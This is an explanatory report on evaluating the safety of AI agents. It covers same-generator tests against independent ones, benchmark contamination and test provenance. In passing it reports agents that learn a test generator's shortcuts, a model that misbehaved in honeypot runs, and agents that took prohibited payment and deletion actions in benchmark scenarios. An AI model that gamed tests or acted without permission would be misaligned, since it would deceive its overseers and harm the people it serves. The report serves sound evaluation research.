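A developer can run a same-generator test after every training run without waiting for anyone else to write scenarios. Even with a fair grader, the score is a poor estimate of the failure rate in deployment. But it can be good evidence on narrower questions that developers often have, such as whether a training run worked at all or whether today's version is worse than last week's.

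### What a failed test shows

In a same-generator test, a trained agent has already practised on the same risks and tools, and any shortcut it learned in training still works. If it fails anyway, it probably hasn't learned the safe behaviour. The agents that Zhou and colleagues trained acted unsafely in about a third of SEDA scenarios, so SEDA alone was enough to show that they weren't ready to work unsupervised. Anthropic likewise had evidence that training had fallen short when Claude Sonnet 4 still misbehaved in 15% of honeypot runs after training on imitations of them. Anthropic could learn much less from the near-zero rates of later versions, because shortcuts could also have produced them.

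The earlier formula for uncovered situations shows why failure is more informative than success. Let c be the share of deployment situations that the generator covers faithfully, e_G the failure rate on the test and e_D the failure rate in deployment. Then

c·e_G ≤ e_D ≤ c·e_G + (1 − c).

Suppose c is 60%. An agent that fails 20% of the test will fail in at least 12% of real cases, however well it does elsewhere. The earlier agent failed only 2% of the test, but it could fail in anywhere from 1.2% to 41.2% of real cases, so we can conclude little about deployment from its good score.

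The lower limit holds only if the scenarios are faithful. Some failures come from flaws in the test, like the ToolEmu failures that people did not confirm as real risks, so a developer should read a sample of the failures before giving up on a training method.

### Comparing versions of one agent

Same-generator tests are also good at catching regressions, because both versions of an agent can run on the same scenarios. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one fails 34. If each version ran on a different set of scenarios, that difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.05). But if they ran on the same set, and both failed 17 scenarios, the old one alone failed 3 and the new one alone failed 17, the evidence that the new version does worse on these tests is much stronger (p ≈ 0.003). The developer should still look at the 17 new failures, since an agent that has stopped relying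 on a shortcut may also score lower.

Generated tests can rank some kinds of variants correctly. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, studied systems in which a language model answers questions using excerpts retrieved from a collection of documents. For each of four collections, they compared about 100 questions from people with 100 that GPT-4o wrote. They first ranked four systems that differed only in their search settings. The two sets of questions produced similar rankings, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.84 on one measure of answer quality and 0.67 on two others. The systems consistently scored lower on the human questions, so the generated questions were a better guide to the systems' order than to their scores.

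When van Elburg and colleagues varied the language model instead, the rankings often disagreed and sometimes reversed. They suspect that the style of the generated questions and answers favoured certain models. Even in the first experiment, the rankings hardly agreed on one measure (τ = 0.08). The top excerpt was usually enough to answer a generated question but often not one written by a human, so the generated test couldn't show the benefit of retrieving more. Similarly, if the danger in an agent test is always in the first file the agent opens, the test can't show which version of the agent searches more carefully.

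How well a same-generator score predicts deployment performance also depends on which model writes the test. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), models' accuracies on generated and human-written questions had a correlation of 0.743 overall, but only 0.276 when gpt-4.1-mini wrote the generated questions, apparently because it made them too easy. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) similarly found that model-written versions of human benchmarks were often valid but easier for models. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of bibliographic tasks with a machine-written corpus, warns that its rankings may be biased by an unknown amount, because neural search systems tend to rank machine-written text above equivalent human text.

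### Rankings that survive a change of test

The best evidence that rankings can outlast scores comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2 by repeating the steps that had produced the original ImageNet test, with photos from the same website and a similar period. Models lost 11 to 14 points on the 10,000 new images, but their order hardly changed. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third. AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. In percentages, the relation was

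new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope. For ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old test, the formula gives 66.7%, and its actual score was 67.0%.

Recht and colleagues considered three causes for the drop. Chance could explain only about one point. If years of tuning models on the same test had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one, but the slope above 1 shows that they gained more. The remaining cause was a difference between the two sets of images, and the team could almost exactly recover the old scores by using only the easiest new images. So even a careful attempt to rerun a pipeline produced a noticeably harder test.

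Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity across more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of new data. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on unfamiliar data, after converting both with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation (R²). For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on later years and on the region where they did worst, it explained 98.4%. Changing a model's size, settings or training time usually moved it along the line.

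They also proved that such a line appears in a simple case. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, and the new data moves the centres of the clouds in a random direction. For a linear classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_new) − (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc_old)| ≤ (β/γσ)·√(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

Here α rescales the original distance between the classes, γ rescales the spread of each cloud, σ is the original spread, and β is the size of the random move. With many dimensions, the right-hand side is close to zero because a random direction almost certainly overlaps little with the features the classifier uses.

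The proof requires the change in the data to be independent of the classifier. That is doubtful for an agent trained on generated scenarios, because real scenarios lack the generator's cues, and the agent may have learned to use those cues.

### Where the relation breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to their own result. In the tumour detection data from WILDS, models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate on a new one. On a set of small photos with random noise added, the line explained only 44% of the variation.

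Higher scores on familiar data can even go with lower scores elsewhere. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks pretrained on the tumour data. They did this many times for each network, with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of classifiers to rely on different features. Within a single network, accuracy on the new hospital often rose with accuracy on the familiar hospitals up to a point, then fell as familiar accuracy kept rising. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, which may explain why earlier studies had missed it. They also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets.

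This weakens the case for using a same-generator test to decide when to stop training, because the best version for deployment may be an earlier one with a slightly lower score. This also means a line fitted to very different models may not hold for small changes to one model.

A positive correlation across a whole test can hide a large group of cases where the correlation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four sources and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on the familiar sources and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. They then searched for test images on which the correlation was negative, and found a group of 55,000, or 77% of the test set, where it was −0.60. Because they searched for such a group, its size doesn't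 show how often the correlation would be negative in a natural group of patients. But they checked the result on models they hadn't used in the search, and random groups of images kept a strong positive correlation. In an agent test, a positive overall correlation could similarly hide one kind of task where safety gets worse as the score improves.

A tight line can also mean that the outside test is too similar to the training data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) works out when a change of data reveals that a model relies on shortcuts, and shows that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets it checks still have the line, so they probably don't test for shortcuts well. If an outside agent test gives its dangerous files important-sounding names, as the developer's own test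 does, the two tests may agree closely and miss the same problem.

According to *ODP-Bench* (2025), methods that predict a model's performance on unfamiliar data also fail on groups of data with strong shortcuts, but five of them worked reasonably well on groups without any.

### How well ATBench ranks other models

The January version of ATBench shows what a generator's test can and can't rank. The table gives the accuracy that *AgentDoG* reports for eight general models on ATBench and on R-Judge, the outside test. The developers had not trained any of the eight on their pipeline.

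| Model | ATBench | Rank | R-Judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 1 | 90.8 | 3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 87.2 | 2 | 94.3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.6 | 3 | 85.1 | 5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.6 | 4 | 95.2 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.0 | 5 | 89.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 6 | 68.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4 | 7 | 68.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6 | 8 | 53.7 | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

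ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 18.5) / 504 ≈ 0.78.

ATBench therefore ranks these models in roughly the same order as R-Judge, although with only eight models the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.2 to 0.96. Most of the agreement comes from separating the five strong models from the three weak ones. Among the top five, the correlation is 0.10, so ATBench helps little in choosing among them. Three of those five also voted on ATBench's labels, which may have raised their scores.

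Seven of the eight models also have scores on the April version by Li and colleagues. Six of the seven scored lower than in January, but their ranking agreed more closely with their ranking on R-Judge (0.95, up from 0.81).

These results don't show that ATBench can rank a guard trained on data from its own generator. Ranked with the eight general models, the Llama-based AgentDoG guard comes second of nine on ATBench but sixth on R-Judge. The Qwen3-4B guard falls only from first to third. The general models had to do well on ATBench through general ability, which also helps on R-Judge, while the guards could also gain points by learning the generator's patterns.

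An experiment by Miller and colleagues supports this explanation. They tested models trained on ImageNet, with no further training, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, and on a reproduction of that set. These models followed a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10, and their scores dropped less from the first test to the second. A relation between generator scores and deployment performance that was measured on models never trained on the generator would therefore probably be too optimistic for a model that was trained on it.

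### Conditions for transfer

A same-generator score is more likely to hold in deployment if the generator covers nearly everything the agent will meet. To check this, the developer can take a random sample of real tasks and count how many fit none of the generator's scenario types. If 5% don't fit, and the generator represents the rest accurately, an agent that fails 2% of the test will fail at most 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9% of real tasks.

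The developer also shouldn't have used the test to choose the model. Suppose 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 10%, and the developer picks the one with the best score on 1,000 scenarios. If their sampling errors are independent, the chosen version's measured failure rate will be about 1.8 percentage points too low on average. Retesting it on new scenarios from the same generator would remove this bias, but not an advantage that comes from the generator's shortcuts.

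The agent's behaviour must not depend on surface cues either. A developer can check this by changing a cue while keeping the danger the same. In the payroll scenario, the workbook could have a dull name like "book2_old" and the office manager could be in no hurry. The agent should still ask before deleting the file. It should also be willing to delete an empty file called "payroll FINAL" if the user has confirmed that it is rubbish. These checks cover only the cues that someone thought of, so the developer still needs to measure how scores on the generator's test relate to scores on a test from outside the generator.

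### From a test score to a deployment estimate

1. Collect past models that have scores on both the same-generator test and an outside test. They should have trained on the same generator, in much the same way as the new model.
2. Convert each score with the probit function. Call the same-generator results x and the outside results y.
3. Fit a straight line, y = a + bx, and calculate the typical distance of the points from it, s = √[Σ(y − a − bx)² / (n − 2)].
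4. For a new model with same-generator result x₀, calculate the estimate and its 95% interval:

 a + bx₀ ± t·s·√[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²],

 where x̄ is the average of x and t comes from the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom.
5. Convert the estimate and both ends of the interval back to percentages.

The eight general models can illustrate the calculation, although they don't meet the requirement in step 1. Their line is y = 0.426 + 0.906x, with s = 0.41 and t = 2.45. The AgentDoG guard based on Qwen3-4B scored 92.8% on ATBench, so x₀ is 1.46. The line predicts 1.75 ± 1.25, which is 96% on R-Judge with an interval of 69% to 99.9%. The guard's actual score was 91.8%.

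The line predicts about 93% for the other two guards, which scored 91.7% and 78.2%. All three guards scored below their estimates, as we would expect if they had partly learned the generator's patterns. But their untrained base models also fell below the line, so training may not be the reason. All three scores are also well within the wide intervals around their estimates.

More past models and a tighter relation would make the estimate useful. With 20 past models and s = 0.1, an estimate of 90% that falls within those models' usual range would have an interval of about 86% to 94%. Twenty saved versions from a single training run would not count as 20 models, because they share most of their training history. Correlations can also require many models to stabilise. Salaudeen and colleagues needed 610 models of the tumour data before adding another changed the correlation by less than 1%.

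The result estimates whatever y measures. R-Judge uses short, curated records rather than real deployments, so a developer who wants an estimate for deployment needs past scores from a naturalistic test or from labelled samples of real use. The line becomes unreliable when the developer changes the generator or the training method, or when a new model scores higher than all the past ones, as the guard with a score of 92.8% did.

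A small outside sample can show when the relation no longer holds. Suppose the line predicts that a new agent will handle 86% to 94% of outside cases safely, but it handles only 75 of 100 safely. The 95% interval for that result is about 66% to 82%, entirely below the prediction, so the developer should stop using the line for that agent.

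## How can a team obtain and report a test that is independent of its training data?

A team can use an independent test that someone else has built, pay outsiders to write one, or build one from real events. A test from any of these sources can still overlap with the training data, and an independent test can become less independent as developers train on it or tune to it. The team therefore also has to report what each test shares with the agent's training.

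### Outside benchmarks and evaluators

The easiest way to obtain an independent test is to use a published benchmark. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether office agents check that they have permission before they act. In one scenario, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's records lowers it to 50,000. The notice is already in force in the unsafe version and takes effect later in a matching legitimate version. The benchmark has 375 scenarios built from 79 base items. Running all of them once took between 4.4 and 15.5 million tokens, depending on the model.

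Agents running Claude models wrote DeputyBench's items, so training scenarios generated by Claude would share a generating model with it. Zhao and Lin compared their test environment with those of 17 other agent safety benchmarks, relying mostly on abstracts and project descriptions, and their comparison can help a developer find other overlaps. Six of the 17 simulate their tools inside the test program. One of these, ConVerse, takes its simulated environment from ToolEmu, so it would be a poor test for an agent trained on ToolEmu tasks.

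Government institutes can supply tests too. In the joint evaluation by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, Baek and colleagues agreed on 12 scenarios, and each institute then built its own tools and data to run them. A failure that appears in both institutes' tests is unlikely to come from a flaw in one institute's tools or data. But the same people wrote the scenarios for both tests, and 12 scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate.

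Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt sent to Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who missed that entry would have scored the wrong model on some tasks.

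### Scenarios written to order

A team can pay authors who have never seen its risk taxonomy, prompts or training scenarios to write the test scenarios. The authors need to know the agent's tools, users and job, and the rules it must follow. Any example scenario the team gives them may shape what they write, as the example about two dogs seems to have done in SNLI. The contract should specify whether the authors may draft with a language model, and which one.

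This is expensive. If each scenario takes an author four hours and a reviewer one hour, at $60 an hour, 200 scenarios cost $60,000. Teams shouldn't skimp on the review. When language models reviewed 18 new items for DeputyBench, they sent back 10 for changes. Two security experts later checked the benchmark's correct answers over two weeks.

### Incidents and production records

Those 18 items draw on 37 publicly documented cases, such as a town's mistaken bank transfer and a hospital handover sheet that reached the wrong person, and they revealed failures that the other items missed. GPT 6 Astra took a prohibited action in 5 of 561 risky runs, all on four items in which the only evidence of permission came from the person making the request. Without those four items, its safety score would have been perfect. Seed 2.1 Pro acted safely in 86% of runs on the ordinary items, but in only 30%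 on five items where a later notice overrode the policy file. The incidents evidently added something new to the test, although these groups of items are small and a language model still wrote them.

HINTBench has 536 synthetic records and 60 that Wang and colleagues rebuilt from office audits. The guard model ShieldAgent scored far below the best general model on the synthetic records (an average F1 of 53 against 80), but tied for first on the rebuilt ones, at about 78. Wang and colleagues warn that the rebuilt set is too small for a stable ranking. If a guard catches 24 of the 30 risky records in the rebuilt set, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Some of the synthetic scenarios also started from patterns in internal audits, so the two sets partly share an origin.

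Production records contain real user requests, but the developer needs permission to use them, and someone has to label them. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's process for testing a guard that keeps customer-facing agents to their intended job. A stronger model judges sampled interactions without seeing the guard's decision. People then review the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. They need the second group to find mistakes that both models make.

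Uber separates the examples it uses to improve the guard from those it uses to test it, and keeps related conversations and near-copies on the same side of the split. It also limits how many examples come from any one source, so one busy attacker can't dominate the test. Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2%, but outsiders can't check these figures because the traffic is private.

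### How a test loses its independence

The best-known way a test loses its independence is item leakage, in which test items appear in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models without later fine-tuning) by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other items from the same tests, including 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place among the four models to last. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without having seen them.

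Publicly available safety datasets are just as likely to appear in training data as those ability benchmarks. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that well-known prompt-injection datasets are in the pretraining data of any detector built on a modern language model.

Showing how much this inflates safety scores is harder. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on about 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that the guards may have trained on the public prompts. But 93% of the new prompts are harmful, compared with roughly 60% of the public ones, so a guard that flagged nothing would score about 40% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. Many of the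 new prompts also disguise a harmful request as business or research, which may make them harder.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench. The change of task may explain the drop, because protectai-v2 detects injected instructions, while the JailbreakBench prompts are plain harmful and harmless requests.

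A generator can also imitate a test without copying any of its items, as Anthropic's did with the honeypots. Changing the test slightly can expose this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 coding tasks and on modified versions of them. The model's success rate was 83.8% on the originals and 68.0% on the modified versions, though part of the drop may be because some modified tasks were harder.

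Finally, a team can tune its system to a test without training on it. Pal and colleagues studied their guard's mistakes on PAGE, a benchmark they had built, and reworded the guard's list of permitted requests. Accuracy on PAGE rose from 93.2% to 95.9%. They also checked the improvement on held-out splits, which was necessary because the rewording had targeted mistakes on PAGE's own messages.

### Private and refreshed tests

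A team can keep a test private to stop its items from leaking. That solves only part of the problem, according to Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*. They list five kinds of exposure that can raise a score:

- The item itself was in the training data.
- The document behind the item was in the training data.
- The model learned an outcome it was supposed to predict.
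- The training data contained many items with the same pattern.
- The agent found the answer during the test.

A private test prevents only the first. A shared scenario generator is an example of the fourth.

Private tests also require trust in whoever runs them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that the curator alone controls access, updates and scoring. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) cites FrontierMath, a hidden mathematics benchmark. Its creator, Epoch AI, did not disclose OpenAI's funding until after OpenAI had announced its score. Even an independent curator may have to reveal the questions to the developer to use them. To test Claude Fable 5, evaluators had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days. The evaluators could then no longer guarantee that the test was secret, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic trained on the prompts.

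Adding new items to a test helps against leaks. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates a test, so that anyone can produce new items. For agent scenarios, however, a developer can also use the published generator to make training data, and testing on new scenarios from it is then a same-generator test. New authors and new incidents are a better source of scenarios.

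A team can also make an independent test last longer by dividing it in two. Developers use one part as they work and keep the other sealed until a release. If scores rise on the first part but not on the sealed part, the team has tuned its agent to the first part and should replace that part.

### A provenance table

PAGE shows why reporting a test's sources is not enough to establish its independence. Pal and colleagues report where its 2,076 main messages came from: Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 972, templates produced 582, 288 are valid requests sent to the wrong agent, and 234 came from AgentDojo. They deliberately chose a generator from a different model family than the guard. But the labels follow the same list of permitted requests that the guard receives. PAGE can therefore show that the guard follows the list, but not that the list is right. Seeing the list also gives the guard an advantage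 over a comparison model that scored 85.7% without it.

A provenance table should therefore name every component that a test shares with training, including the grader and the labelling rules. Where the team can't know, it should write "unknown", which the disclosure form by Angulo and colleagues also allows. Here is an example for an invented office agent, with scores showing the percentage of scenarios handled safely:

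| Test | Scenarios | Shared with training | Earlier use | Base → trained | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own generator | 1,000 | Everything except the items | Weekly, to choose versions | 62.0 → 95.0 | 33.0 (30 to 36) |
| Public benchmark | 300 | Part of the taxonomy; leaked items unknown | Twice | 58.0 → 80.0 | 22.0 (17 to 27) |
| Contracted authors | 200 | Tool library, grader | None | 60.0 → 76.0 | 16.0 (9 to 23) |
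| Rebuilt incidents | 60 | Grader | None | 55.0 → 68.3 | 13.3 (1 to 26) |
| Production records | 500 | Tool library, grader | None | 94.0 → 96.0 | 2.0 (0 to 4) |

The intervals use the fact that both versions of the agent ran on the same scenarios. Let n be the number of scenarios, b the number that only the trained agent handled safely, and c the number that only the base model did. Then

gain = (b − c)/n, with a margin of 1.96·√[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n.

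For the contracted test, b is 42 and c is 10, which gives 16 points with a margin of 6.7.

The formula treats scenarios as independent, so it gives intervals that are too narrow when many scenarios are variants of one item. In DeputyBench, Seed 2.1 Turbo acted safely in 62.7% of 561 risky runs. If the runs were independent, the interval would be about 59% to 67%. Zhao and Lin instead resampled whole tasks, with all their variants, and got 54% to 71%.

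The production gain is small partly because of the ceiling effect, but training also removed a smaller share of the failures in production, a third compared with 87% on the generator's own test. The grader is shared in every row except perhaps the public benchmark's, so people should also check a sample of its verdicts.

### Objections to independent tests

A few hundred independent scenarios can be enough to detect an inflated result. In the example, 200 contracted scenarios show that the generator's test overstates the gain by 17 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The 60 incidents are too few to measure the gain well. Even if the agent had handled all 60 safely, its true failure rate on such cases could be as high as about 6%. The team can still use them to find new kinds of failure. Needing only hundreds of independent scenarios, rather than the thousands in a training pool,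 also makes cost less of a problem.

Different labelling rules are a more serious problem. PAGE has 180 messages that combine a permitted request with a forbidden one, and the guard blocks 92% of them. The same decisions give the guard an overall accuracy of 95.6% if these messages should be blocked and 88.6% if they should not. Before comparing two tests, a team should have the same people label a sample of both using one written rule.

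An independent test may also be harder for reasons unrelated to safety. The base score corrects for some of this, and a crossed design corrects for more of it. Test authors can also check whether their items are fair. DeputyBench pairs every risky scenario with a legitimate one that a competent agent should complete. Reviewers examined 53 failures on the legitimate scenarios and traced 35 to faulty items, usually because the agent had no way to look up an amount or a limit.

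An agent can also look safe because it completes few tasks. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety criterion "NA" if the agent never reached the relevant step. They left NAs out of the safety score and counted them separately. A high score with many NAs means that the agent seldom reached the steps that tested its safety.

### What developers disclose

Published reports seldom contain enough information to fill in a provenance table. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. Only 5% fully reported whether test items might have been in the training data, and 8% fully reported whether the model had trained on similar patterns. None covered all five kinds of exposure, and system cards disclosed the least. The coders often disagreed, so the percentages are rough. They also looked only at the first capability score in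 each document, and safety scores might be reported in more or less detail.

According to the summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the model had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Readers can tell from the word "external" that an outside group wrote the test, but not whether the training scenarios resembled it or how the model scored before safety training. A developer can disclose such overlap without publishing the training data, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they named the two production Claude models that had been trained on imitation honeypots.
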